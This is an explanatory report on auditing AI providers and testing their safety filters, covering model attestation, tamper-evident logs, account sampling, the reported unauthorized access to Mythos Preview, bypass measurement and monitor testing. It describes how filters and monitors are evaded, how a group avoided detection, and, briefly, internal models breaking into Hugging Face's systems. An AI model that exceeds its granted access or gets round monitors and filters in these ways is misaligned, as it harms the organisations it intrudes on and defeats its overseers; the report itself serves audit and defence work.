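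The main obstacle to checking Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is that the auditor needs a copy of the claimed model. The company could let auditors run the calculation inside its own facilities. Otherwise, auditors could compare the endpoint's answers with those from a reference endpoint that inspectors have already checked. Cai and colleagues tried a comparison test on open models and found that it did no better than chance when a compressed copy gave 20% of the answers. They also warn that a provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Auditors should therefore send varied, ordinary-looking requests from accounts that the provider cannot link to them.

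Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so their answers should look alike on requests that trigger no filter, and a test of writing style cannot show which product is answering. An auditor has to test the safeguards instead, for example by sending harmless requests that the provider has confirmed its filters will block. On Fable 5, each of these should have produced a notice and an answer from Claude Opus 4.8. On a version with cyber safeguards lifted, the cyber requests should get through, while requests that trigger any remaining filter should not. An auditor using Mei and colleagues' test on Fable 5 would also have to exclude answers that came with a notice, or the test might flag a model switch that Anthropic had disclosed.

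This check shows which filters were on for that account at that time, but not how strong they were. A provider that recognised the auditor's account could also turn the filters on for that account alone.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation is signed technical evidence that a stated piece of software or a stated model is what is actually running. With attestation, an auditor does not have to guess the model from its answers. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected mode in which the hardware encrypts a program's memory so that even the computer's operator cannot read or alter it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how this works on current AI chips. In outline:

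1. The server starts in protected mode.
2. As the software loads, the processor calculates a hash of it. A hash is a short string that works like a fingerprint, and changing even one character of the software gives a different hash.
3. The processor signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The AI chip supplies a signed report of its own.
4. The auditor checks the signatures and compares the hash with the one that the approved software should produce.

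Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, found that protected mode reduced throughput by only about 1–3% when they configured the software well, and by 30–40% when they configured it poorly. Cai and colleagues had measured a loss of less than 3% on an older chip under heavy load. Both papers measured speed, and Asad and Grunseid explicitly assumed that protected mode was secure. Their result therefore shows that a provider could use it with little loss of speed, but not that it would withstand an attack.

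The harder part for an auditor is knowing which hash is correct. A match shows which software the server runs, but someone still has to establish that this software includes the right model and filters. Cai and colleagues say the serving software would need open-source components and users would need a way to check the model's hash. A company that wants to keep its code private could let inspectors read the code, build the software from it themselves and publish only the hash. Each change to the filters would produce a new hash, which outsiders could rely on only after inspectors had reviewed the change.

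The hash also has to cover the right machines. If the filters run on separate servers, the servers that run the model could have identical hashes for Fable and Mythos. An auditor would need attestation for the whole path a request takes, including the filters, the account check, and the rule that sends blocked requests to another model. Even then, the provider could run the same model without filters on another server that never produces an attestation.

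Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation also requires trust in the chip manufacturer's keys and design, and that it does not extend to Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium chips. A provider that served one model on several kinds of chip might be able to attest only part of its service.

Song proposes a mathematical proof instead. The provider publishes a commitment that fixes its model and hidden instructions without revealing them. After answering a request, it produces a proof that the committed model gave that answer. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer. To reduce computation, the proof covers only a random selection of the steps in the calculation.

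The method still has large gaps. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the words in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. A proof for a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, took about seven and a half minutes on a graphics processor. The first version also doesn't cover separate safety classifiers, so a proof could show that Fable's underlying model wrote an answer but not that Fable's filters had checked it. Song suggests that a provider could cover these classifiers with a separate commitment.

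### Whether use stays within the approved purpose

The evidence about purpose is split between the provider, which has the requests, and the customer, which has the contract that made the work legitimate.

To check a session, an auditor would match the request to an authorisation that names the system under test. They would then contact the system's owner directly, since a dishonest customer could forge the authorisation. They have to do this fairly soon after the session, because Anthropic keeps traffic for only 30 days, so a single annual visit would miss most of the year.

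These sessions may contain a customer's private code or details of unfixed flaws. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing this kind of information on site to part of the audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it for the auditors.

A customer could still misuse the model without leaving a trace in the provider's records. For example, an approved firm could find a flaw during an authorised test and later use it against another company that runs the same software. An audit of the sessions can find unauthorised work, but it cannot track what happens to the results after they leave the system.

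### The April 2026 access to Mythos Preview

The forum members who reportedly got into Mythos Preview the day it was announced were not on any customer list. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported their access two weeks later, on 21 April, citing a person familiar with the matter and documentation that its reporters viewed.

Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's account of how a group got into the model. The group met in a Discord channel for people who hunt for information about unreleased models. One member had permission to use Anthropic models through contract work evaluating them for another company. The group then guessed Mythos's online address from the format of Anthropic's earlier model addresses, which a data breach at the AI training startup Mercor had revealed. They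 built simple websites with the model and avoided cybersecurity requests so that Anthropic would be less likely to notice. Bloomberg's source said the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its core systems, according to The Next Web. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote on 23 April that the group still had access.

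Anthropic's statement supports Bloomberg's account of how the group got access but does not confirm the details. The documents make the report more credible than a rumour. The claim that the group meant no harm has less support, because it comes from an anonymous source who may have wanted the group to look harmless. Anthropic's lack of evidence for wider access is only as informative as its records, which had apparently not led it to cut the group off in the first two weeks.

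Most of the checks described above would probably have missed this group. The contractor had permission to use Anthropic models, the group reached the real Mythos Preview, and its requests looked innocent. An auditor who started with the list of Glasswing members could have confirmed every entry without coming across the contractor's employer.

An auditor would have done better to start from the model, by listing the accounts that could technically reach Mythos Preview and comparing them with the approved list. They could also have logged in with an ordinary contractor account and requested the restricted model to see whether the system refused. If Bloomberg's report is right, the group needed only the model's address and an account valid for other work, so the system probably did not effectively check for permission to use Mythos in particular.

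### What a random sample can and cannot find

Auditors often check a random sample of accounts because checking all of them would take too long. If a share *p* of the accounts on a long list is improper, the chance that a sample of *n* accounts includes at least one improper account is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5% are improper and the auditor samples 59, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. If only 1% were improper, the auditor would need to sample 299 accounts for the same chance.

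This calculation assumes that the auditor, not the company, draws the sample and recognises every improper account in it. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the chance of finding one with a sample of 59 falls to about 78%.

A sample can also contain no improper accounts when the full list has a fair number of them. If 100 of 5,000 accounts (2%) are improper, a sample of 59 will miss all of them about 30% of the time. A single improper account can do serious damage, so auditors should check every account when a programme has only a few hundred.

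A sample drawn from the list of accounts cannot find an account that is missing from the list. Suppose the 5,000 recorded accounts are all proper, but 50 other people have access through a contractor's system that nobody recorded. The auditor would find none of those 50 by checking a sample of 59 accounts, or even by checking all 5,000. The 95% figure applies only to accounts on the list.

To look for missing accounts, an auditor needs to compare the list with information that comes from somewhere else:

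- Permissions. The auditor watches an administrator export every account that can reach the model, including those of staff, contractors and automated systems.
- Cloud records. Each cloud provider that offers the model supplies its own list of customers who used it.
- Computing work. The auditor compares the amount of text the servers produced with the amount in the request records. If the servers produced 10 billion words in a week and the records account for 9.7 billion, the company has to explain the other 300 million.

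The comparison of computing work can reveal large hidden uses, such as a whole organisation that is missing from the records. It would not detect a few people building simple websites, because their use would be smaller than the normal measurement error. The comparison also depends on the operator reporting the work done honestly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines a way to measure computing work with analogue sensors on AI chips, which would reduce the need to trust the operator's figures.

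### Signed and tamper-evident logs

An access log records who used the model and when. Its operator could normally edit it, so auditors need a way to detect changes. A digital signature shows who issued an entry and that nobody has altered it since. However, the operator could change an entry and sign it again, or delete it.

A tamper-evident log makes it harder to change or delete entries unnoticed, because each entry includes a hash of the one before it. Suppose the operator deletes entry 400 from a log of 1,000. The hash in entry 401 no longer matches the entry before it. The operator could recalculate the hashes in every later entry, but that would change the final hash, and an auditor who had received the original final hash before the deletion would notice the difference.

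The protection works only if the operator regularly gives the latest hash to someone outside. If nobody outside has it, the operator can rebuild the whole log without anyone knowing. The operator could also keep two logs and show a different one to each auditor, so auditors should compare the hashes they receive.

None of this shows that the log was complete or truthful when the operator wrote it. Song makes a similar objection to signed receipts for AI answers, because a receipt is a statement by the party the auditor suspects.

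Auditors can partly test whether the log is complete by sending requests from ordinary accounts and later asking to see the entries. If the system randomly failed to record 5% of requests, 59 test requests would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one missing entry. But auditors can test only the routes they know about. Test requests sent through Anthropic's normal API might all appear in the log even if a contractor's system kept no log.

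### On-site inspection

Research on international AI agreements addresses a harder version of this problem, in which governments have to check each other's data centres without trusting each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies more than 20 methods and groups them into six layers, each with one method for every part of the task. One is a hardware-backed certificate of what a machine has been running. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them. They add that governments could use the same approaches to regulate companies at home.

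For a restricted model, inspectors could choose servers themselves and request an attestation from each one. They could compare the company's inventory with the machines in the building, watch an administrator display the live permissions, and interview staff in private. This would make several kinds of deception much harder, because the company would have to falsify its machines, records and staff testimony consistently.

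Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about, and a company could change its settings after they leave. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend combining occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after major changes. Visiting only Anthropic's data centres might not have revealed the April access, because the group came in through a contractor's environment. Inspectors would have needed to see the contractor's accounts as well.

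### What classification permits and prevents

The classified threshold and the secret framework limit who can check government-coordinated access, but several kinds of check are still possible.

Inspectors with security clearances could compare the government's approvals with the company's accounts and publish a short conclusion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes having the government's evaluation standards assessed by federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities, technical staff and restrictions on outside work. These centres could probably check access records too. Readers could not examine the evidence themselves, so they would still have to trust the inspectors.

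**Published totals.** The government could publish the number of partners it had approved, refused and removed without naming them. If it reported 140 approvals while a company reported 150 partners with access, someone would have to explain the other ten. Matching totals would be weaker evidence that the two lists agree, since they could contain the same number of partners but different names.

**Sealed commitments.** Officials could publish a hash of the partner list today and release the list in, say, five years. Anyone could then check that the released list produced the same hash. Officials should add a long random number to each name before hashing, or outsiders could test guesses about who was on the list. With a suitable design, officials could also reveal one entry at a time, so that a company could prove it had been a partner without exposing the others. The hash would prevent officials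 from changing the list later without being detected, but it could not show that the list was complete or that the partners deserved their places.

Even with all three, the public could not judge whether the threshold was sensible, and an organisation refused access could not tell whether officials had treated it like the others. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, where the AI Office can also demand access to models, but under published powers in Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, which allow it to involve independent experts. RUSI accepts that government access to models is neither new nor necessarily illegitimate, and objects mainly to criteria that outsiders cannot see.

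Classification could also stop a cleared inspector from reporting a failure. An inspector who found that an unsuitable organisation had access might be able to tell only the officials who had approved that access. Inspection rules would therefore need to name another recipient for the findings, such as a congressional committee with clearance, and settle in advance what inspectors may publish.

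## What a tester must be told and given

Anyone with an ordinary account can try to get past the filters on a public model. The result means little unless the company has stated precisely what the filters should stop and given the tester enough access to find out why each attempt failed.

### Writing a claim that a test could contradict

AI companies' published safety policies rarely contain such claims. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its policy used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A tester cannot show that a company has broken a commitment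 this vague, though companies may do more in practice than they write down.

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* suggests starting from the company's own usage policy. A rule that users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out. The company then adds which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. For a test, it also has to settle some details:

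- Tasks. Which harmful tasks should the safeguards stop?
- Attacker. How skilled is the attacker at hacking, and at getting past AI filters? These are different skills.
- Effort. How many hours, accounts and attempts does the attacker have, and how much money?
- Version. Which model and which filters are under test, and through which product?
- Failure. What result would show that the claim is false?

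Anthropic might claim, to use invented figures, that a security graduate with no experience of evading AI filters cannot get Fable 5 to complete more than two of 100 listed tasks when given 40 hours, $2,000, three accounts and API access with the filters in place on 1 August. The claim is false if such a person gets it to complete three. A tester who gets none completed has provided evidence about similar attackers, but not about a specialist team with six months.

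The product matters because a company can offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms. A GovAI technical report, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, therefore recommends that companies report on the safeguards for each major way they offer a model, instead of once per model.

A July 2026 test shows how much these details help a reader. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four companies' main models for the research organisation FAR.AI. They tried 1,000 random and 500 expert-chosen combinations of known evasion methods on requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They counted a bypass as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. The random search found 63 universal bypasses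 for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither search found any for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Readers can work out the limits of that result because the researchers published their rules. Under those rules, a method that worked on 60% of requests would not count as universal, although it could be very useful to an attacker. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Their methods can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Even if the 1,000 combinations tested were a fair sample, finding no bypass would be consistent with up to about 0.3% of all combinations working, or some 300,000. Timm and colleagues call their standard a minimum and warn that passing it does not guarantee security.

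The company should also state in advance what it will do if the claim fails, such as delaying a release. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses this with an example safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to use.

### Anthropic's four categories of cyber use

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed description of what Fable 5's cyber filters should block. It could serve as the list of tasks in a testable claim.

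| Category | Examples | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, developing malware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
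| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, reverse-engineering malware | Allow (any blocks are probably false positives) |

Prohibited use is the easiest category to test, because every harmful task the model completes counts against the filters. In the low-risk category, the result of a single request doesn't show whether the filters work, since Anthropic expects to allow some requests and block others as part of its safety margin. Testers could assess that category only if the company committed to a rate at which it blocks such requests.

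Several boundaries need judgement:

- Comparison with other models. Whether finding a flaw is high-risk depends on what other models can find. If a rival model finds it in one of 50 attempts, experts could reasonably disagree about whether that is "easily". The company should name the comparison models, the number of attempts and the date.
- Malware analysis. Taking malware apart to understand it is benign, but debugging malware is prohibited. An analyst who repairs a broken sample to watch how it behaves is arguably doing both.
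- Early steps. Listing an organisation's public systems is low-risk, but it is also a normal first step in a penetration test, which is high-risk.
- Scams. Phishing that delivers malware is prohibited, while a scam without malware is outside the scope of these filters. A tester who gets Fable 5 to write a fraudulent email may have found a problem, but not a failure of the cyber filters.

Testers could handle such cases by having several experts label each task independently before the test. If the experts disagree about 15 tasks out of 100, the testers can report the results with and without those 15. They should also keep a dated copy of the categories, because Anthropic says it may add or remove items.

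### What each level of access can establish

With an ordinary account, a tester sees what a customer sees. A successful bypass is strong evidence because it works on the product the company sells. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because a filter may have blocked the request, the model may have refused it, or the model may be unable to do the task. Limits on the number of requests can also leave testers with too few results for reliable statistics (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

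A provider may ban an ordinary account after a series of suspicious requests. The ban is itself a safeguard, but it also ends the test. A research account that is exempt from bans lets the tester keep going and measure the filters alone. Suppose the tester needs 400 attempts to find a bypass this way, while the provider bans ordinary accounts after about 30 attempts. A real attacker might then need 14 accounts. To learn how many attempts trigger a ban, the tester has to run a separate trial with ordinary accounts.

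Some testers can also see the filters' decisions, including a score for how harmful each request looked. They can then tell whether a filter blocked a request or the model refused it, and which filter was responsible. Scores also make it easier to improve an attack, so failing to find a bypass is better evidence of strong filters if the testers had scores. But a bypass found with scores does not show how long an attacker without them would need.

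A tester can use the reduced-safeguard version to see what the filters block. Suppose that version completes 60 of 100 attack tasks, as in the earlier CAISI example. If the tester gets ten answers past the public version's filters but only two work, evading the filters has made two of those 60 tasks possible, which is much less serious than ten successful requests might suggest. Without the comparison, a tester could also mistake a model's lack of skill for good protection.

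Testers need to know which safeguards the company has removed from the version they are testing. A "helpful-only" model has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, while a model with its filters switched off may still refuse them. A customer account for Mythos 5 might not be enough for testing. RUSI distinguishes the access that security defenders receive for their own work from the access that independent evaluators need to test a model, and permission for one does not imply permission for the other.

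Testers can use internal documents and interviews to check the company's own evidence and to learn which weaknesses it already knows about, where it has set the filters' thresholds, and whether it published only its best results. Companies sometimes offer much less. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could not check this itself. Even a tester who reads the full internal reports cannot be sure the company has handed over all of them.

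Testers need monitoring records because a test of the filters alone cannot show whether Anthropic would catch a universal bypass before many people used it. Testers could run 20 attacks from accounts unknown to the monitoring team, then check the records to see when the team noticed each one. If it noticed 15 within two days and never noticed the other five, the testers would have a rough measure of how often and how quickly the team notices attacks. They could not use the records to count real misuse that triggered no alert. The GovAI report says that current evaluations largely focus on model-level safeguards and do not cover all of the monitoring and access controls around the model.

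### What CAISI and AISI received in 2025

Government testers had several of these kinds of access when they examined Anthropic's filters for models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what it gave them:

- early versions of the filters, before release
- several versions of the models, from completely unprotected to fully protected
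- the filters' scores
- details of how the safeguards worked, their known weaknesses and the specific requests they should block
- daily contact with Anthropic's staff during critical phases.

The testers found a range of weaknesses before and after release, including universal bypasses. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response to one bypass, because fixing only that one would have left similar ones open.

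This is Anthropic's own account, but it is fairly credible because the company was admitting faults in its product. It is good evidence that testers with deep access can find serious problems, but weaker evidence that they needed all of that access, since Anthropic did not report what a similar team would have found with less. The results apply only to the filters of 2025.

### What developers have granted since

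Developers have continued to give some outside testers models without safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, both tested such versions in 2026. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's and usually work in the company's offices.

METR carried out the first one in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which internal models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the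 relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Neither assessment tested the filters on a public model, but both show that companies can let outsiders work with sensitive internal systems. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. If those evaluators' work covers public products, they could examine monitoring records and filter settings that remote testers rarely see.

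### Assurance levels and access levels

Two similar sets of labels describe this kind of work. One is the four audit assurance levels (AALs) from Brundage and colleagues, whose cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions, with filters on or off, and limited internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
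| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, all safeguards removable, internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample, and long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and their internals, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that the best experts do not know about |

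An AAL-1 audit would be enough to compare a model's behaviour with its filters on and off, but the auditors would largely have to trust the company's statement that customers get the same filters. At AAL-2, they would check for themselves that the system they tested matches the one in use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

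Access levels, or ALs, describe what testers can see and do. In the scheme by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, AL1 is "black-box" access, in which testers send requests and see the answers but get minimal information about the model. AL2, or "grey-box" access, gives them partial access to the model's internals and substantial information. AL3, or "white-box" access, gives them full access to the internals and comprehensive information. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the defence think tank RUSI, adopts these levels.

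These labels are too broad to describe a test of filters. Charnock and colleagues classify testing with the filters switched off as black-box, but seeing the filters' decisions as grey-box. Two teams could therefore both report "black-box access" when only one had used the unfiltered model. A test report should list what the testers received.

### Time and computing budget

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had only about one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They say that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack time to design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong. But if testing takes longer, the company may change the model before release and leave the testers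 with results for an outdated version.

Testers also need permission to send enough requests. If a filter lets through one harmful request in 1,000, a tester has to send about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. With a limit of 50 requests a day, this would take 60 days. Testing can also be expensive, especially when each attempt is a hacking task that runs for hours. At $5 per attempt, 3,000 attempts would cost $15,000, and testers would need to repeat some on the reduced-safeguard version. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should have generous request limits and enough computing power to repeat their tests.

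### Legal protection for testers

Someone who tests a filter has to send requests that the company normally forbids. Without permission, they risk losing their account or facing a legal claim, even if they report everything they find. Anthropic has a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible ways around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Whether such a programme also protects researchers depends on its terms.

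Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbours", legal protections for people who test in good faith and follow established good practice. Without these conditions, the protections could also cover a criminal who claimed to be doing research. RUSI's report suggests putting similar protections in the contract between the company and the tester. Testers would benefit from a written list of permitted methods and a promise that the company will not sue them or close their accounts for using those methods.

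A contract with the company cannot protect testers from government restrictions. An export control order like the one issued in June 2026 could bar a team's foreign members partway through a test. Teams with staff from several countries should plan in advance who could finish the work.

### Could deeper access create new leaks?

Companies have good reason to worry about giving outsiders this much access. The group that reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview in April did so through a member who evaluated Anthropic's models as a contractor. Hurel and colleagues describe how Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the complete model ended up on a public file-sharing network.

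Meta had handed over the model itself, but testing filters does not require that. Anthropic can run every version on its own servers and close a tester's account if something goes wrong. A leaked list of working bypasses would be harder to contain, because the company would have to fix the filters before attackers used the list.

RUSI's report rates how strongly seven types of access contribute to different security risks. It rates the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous overall. Sending requests and seeing test results are among the least dangerous, but test results still carry a high risk of accidental exposure. The ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and there were few public incidents to check them against. Google supported the project, and AI companies took part in the workshops.

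The testers' own computers may be a weak point. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a Substack article, estimates that frontier AI companies' security is designed to stop criminal groups but not nation-states. A small testing organisation is unlikely to be better protected. The proposed precautions include:

- giving testers access only to what the test requires, through accounts that expire automatically
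- requiring physical security keys for logging in
- keeping the most sensitive documents in a reading room at the company
- recording what testers do and reviewing the records
- requiring testers to report breaches and dangerous discoveries quickly, and to delete data afterwards.

The first of these would probably have helped most in April, but some of the others can weaken the test. If the company records every session, it gets the test questions and could train its filters to block those exact requests. The filters would then do better in the next test without being any better at stopping new attacks. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditors' consent. They also recommend secure environments in which the company cannot watch the tests. Anthropic and AISI have tried one that protects both sides' secrets, but only on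 small systems not in commercial use. Until such environments work at full scale, a third party could hold the session records and open them only after a suspected leak.

### Retesting when filters change

A company can change its filters without changing the model's name. It might loosen a threshold, replace one filter with another, or send some users' requests to a different model. Testers may not notice, so the company has to tell them about changes and give each version of the filters a number or date.

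Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which an audit result names the model version, safety settings and product it covers. If one of these changes significantly, the certificate loses its full status until auditors have reviewed the change. Experts have not yet agreed on which changes should count as significant. Even a seemingly minor change, such as loosening a filter to allow more biology homework, could let through a dangerous request disguised as homework.

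Repeating a full test after every adjustment would be too expensive, so testers could rerun a set of perhaps 200 requests each time, including the bypasses the company says it has fixed, and do a full test after a major change or a serious incident. They should regularly replace some of the 200 with new requests the company has never seen. They would also need continued access to the old version, since a worse score could come from harder requests rather than weaker filters.

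## Measuring how well filters block harmful requests

Testers can use four measures to describe how well a filter works, and a filter can do well on one and badly on another.

- Block rate. This is the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks. If it blocks 190 out of 200, the block rate is 95%.
- False-positive rate. This is the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks.
- Severity. This is how much the answers that get through would help an attacker.
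- Time to bypass. This is the number of hours that experts need to find a way past the filter.

A filter that blocks every request has a perfect block rate but is useless, so testers should publish the block rate and the false-positive rate together, for the same version of the filter.

### What testers count as a block

Testers have to choose whether to count single requests, whole conversations or complete tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows why this choice matters. It reports a test on ExploitBench, in which a model has to write working attacks on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%), but after an average of 27 turns (steps of the model's work). If the model finished a useful part of an attack before it was flagged, the 99.3% overstates the protection.

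Results also depend on which layer the testers measured. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits the improvement to new training of the model itself. Its classifiers are a separate layer, so the complete product may block more than 91.5%. The comparison between the two models is more informative than either percentage, because a harder set of requests would probably have lowered both scores. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, about a fifth of the earlier model's 41%.

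### What a clean test supports

If a filter blocks all *n* harmful requests that testers send, its true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. As with a sample of accounts, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*, which gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

If a filter blocks all 300 harmful requests in a test, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3/300, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. A filter that failed 1% of the time or more would block all 300 at most about 5% of the time.

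The limit rises if the filter fails, to about 4.7/*n* with one failure and 7.8/*n* with three. On ExploitBench, three of 410 attempts went unflagged, so the limit is about 1.9%.

That calculation wrongly treats all 410 attempts as independent. Anthropic ran ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws, and attempts at the same flaw tend to be similar. If all three misses involved the same flaw, the filters missed 30% of the attempts at it. In the worst case, the test provides little more information than 41 independent trials, and even 41 trials with no misses would show only that the miss rate is probably below about 7%.

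### Why the limit does not carry over to an attacker

The 3/*n* limit applies to the average failure rate on requests like those the testers sampled. An attacker will look for the requests the filter handles worst instead of choosing them at random.

Two filters with the same block rate can differ in how well they stop an attacker. In a hypothetical example, filter A fails at random on one harmful request in 1,000, while filter B always fails on requests with one unusual feature, which one in 1,000 of the testers' requests has. Both filters have a block rate of 99.9%, and each has about a 74% chance of blocking every request in a random test of 300. An attacker gets through filter A about once in 1,000 requests, but an attacker who discovers filter B's weakness can put the feature into every request and get through every time.

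Testers who sent more random requests would eventually find that filter B fails on 0.1% of them, but they could not tell from that rate alone that an attacker could raise it to 100%. To learn that, they have to study the failures, try to reproduce them, and deliberately search for weaknesses as an attacker would.

Anthropic automated some of this testing. It built an attacking agent from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training, and gave it up to 400 turns to get a target model to complete short cyber tasks. The agent could start again when a filter blocked it. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, each with its normal safeguards, and it got Fable 5 to complete 5%. Anthropic doubts that the 5% indicates a significant weakness, because some of the tasks are simple and have legitimate uses.

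This is better evidence than a fixed list of requests because the attacker could adapt to what the filter did. But the test involved only one attacker, and a more skilled one might have done much better than 5%. The 3/*n* formula cannot be used to estimate how much better.

### Why most blocks can be mistaken

If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a filter blocks will be harmless, even if the filter is very accurate. In a hypothetical example, customers send 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. The filter blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones.

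| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| All requests | 50,940 | 949,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 990 of the 50,940 blocks, or about 2%, are correct. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, about 95% of the same filter's blocks would be correct. Using a test result to predict what customers will experience therefore requires knowing what share of real traffic is harmful.

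A provider in this position cannot treat one block as proof of bad intent. If it closed an account after every block, nearly all of the closures would be mistakes. At one minute per block, its staff would need about 850 hours to check the blocks from these million requests. Anthropic sends blocked requests to a weaker model, which does less damage than closing the account when the filter is wrong.

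A second check also helps. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's cyber filters work in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model. The system uses both results to decide whether to block. If a second stage in the example above cleared 90% of the harmless requests that the first stage had flagged and blocked 98% of the harmful ones, the system would block about 970 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones. About 16% of its blocks would then be correct, but it would let through 20 more harmful requests than the first stage alone.

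### The safety margin and its cost to defenders

A filter usually gives each request a score for how harmful it looks, and the provider chooses the score at which the filter starts to block. Anthropic creates its safety margin by setting this score low, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. The margin also gives some protection against bypasses, because someone who gets slightly past the filter may only get answers to requests that were probably harmless anyway.

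As the margin widens, the filter blocks many more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. If the provider in the hypothetical example widened its margin until the filter caught 99.9% of harmful requests and blocked 10% of harmless ones, it would stop nine more harmful requests and block 49,950 more harmless ones, or 5,550 for each additional harmful request stopped. That might be worthwhile if the nine requests could lead to attacks on hospitals, but it would not be if they were about flaws that any public model could find.

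An overall false-positive rate also doesn't show whose requests are wrongly blocked. If security work made up 5% of all harmless requests, a filter that blocked all of it and no other harmless requests would have a false-positive rate of only 5%. Defenders would still be unable to use the model for their work.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives a launch figure of under 5% for the share of sessions that triggered the safeguards. This figure has the same limitation, and it is not a false-positive rate, because it counts sessions instead of requests and includes correct blocks. Security teams would need a separate figure for their own work.

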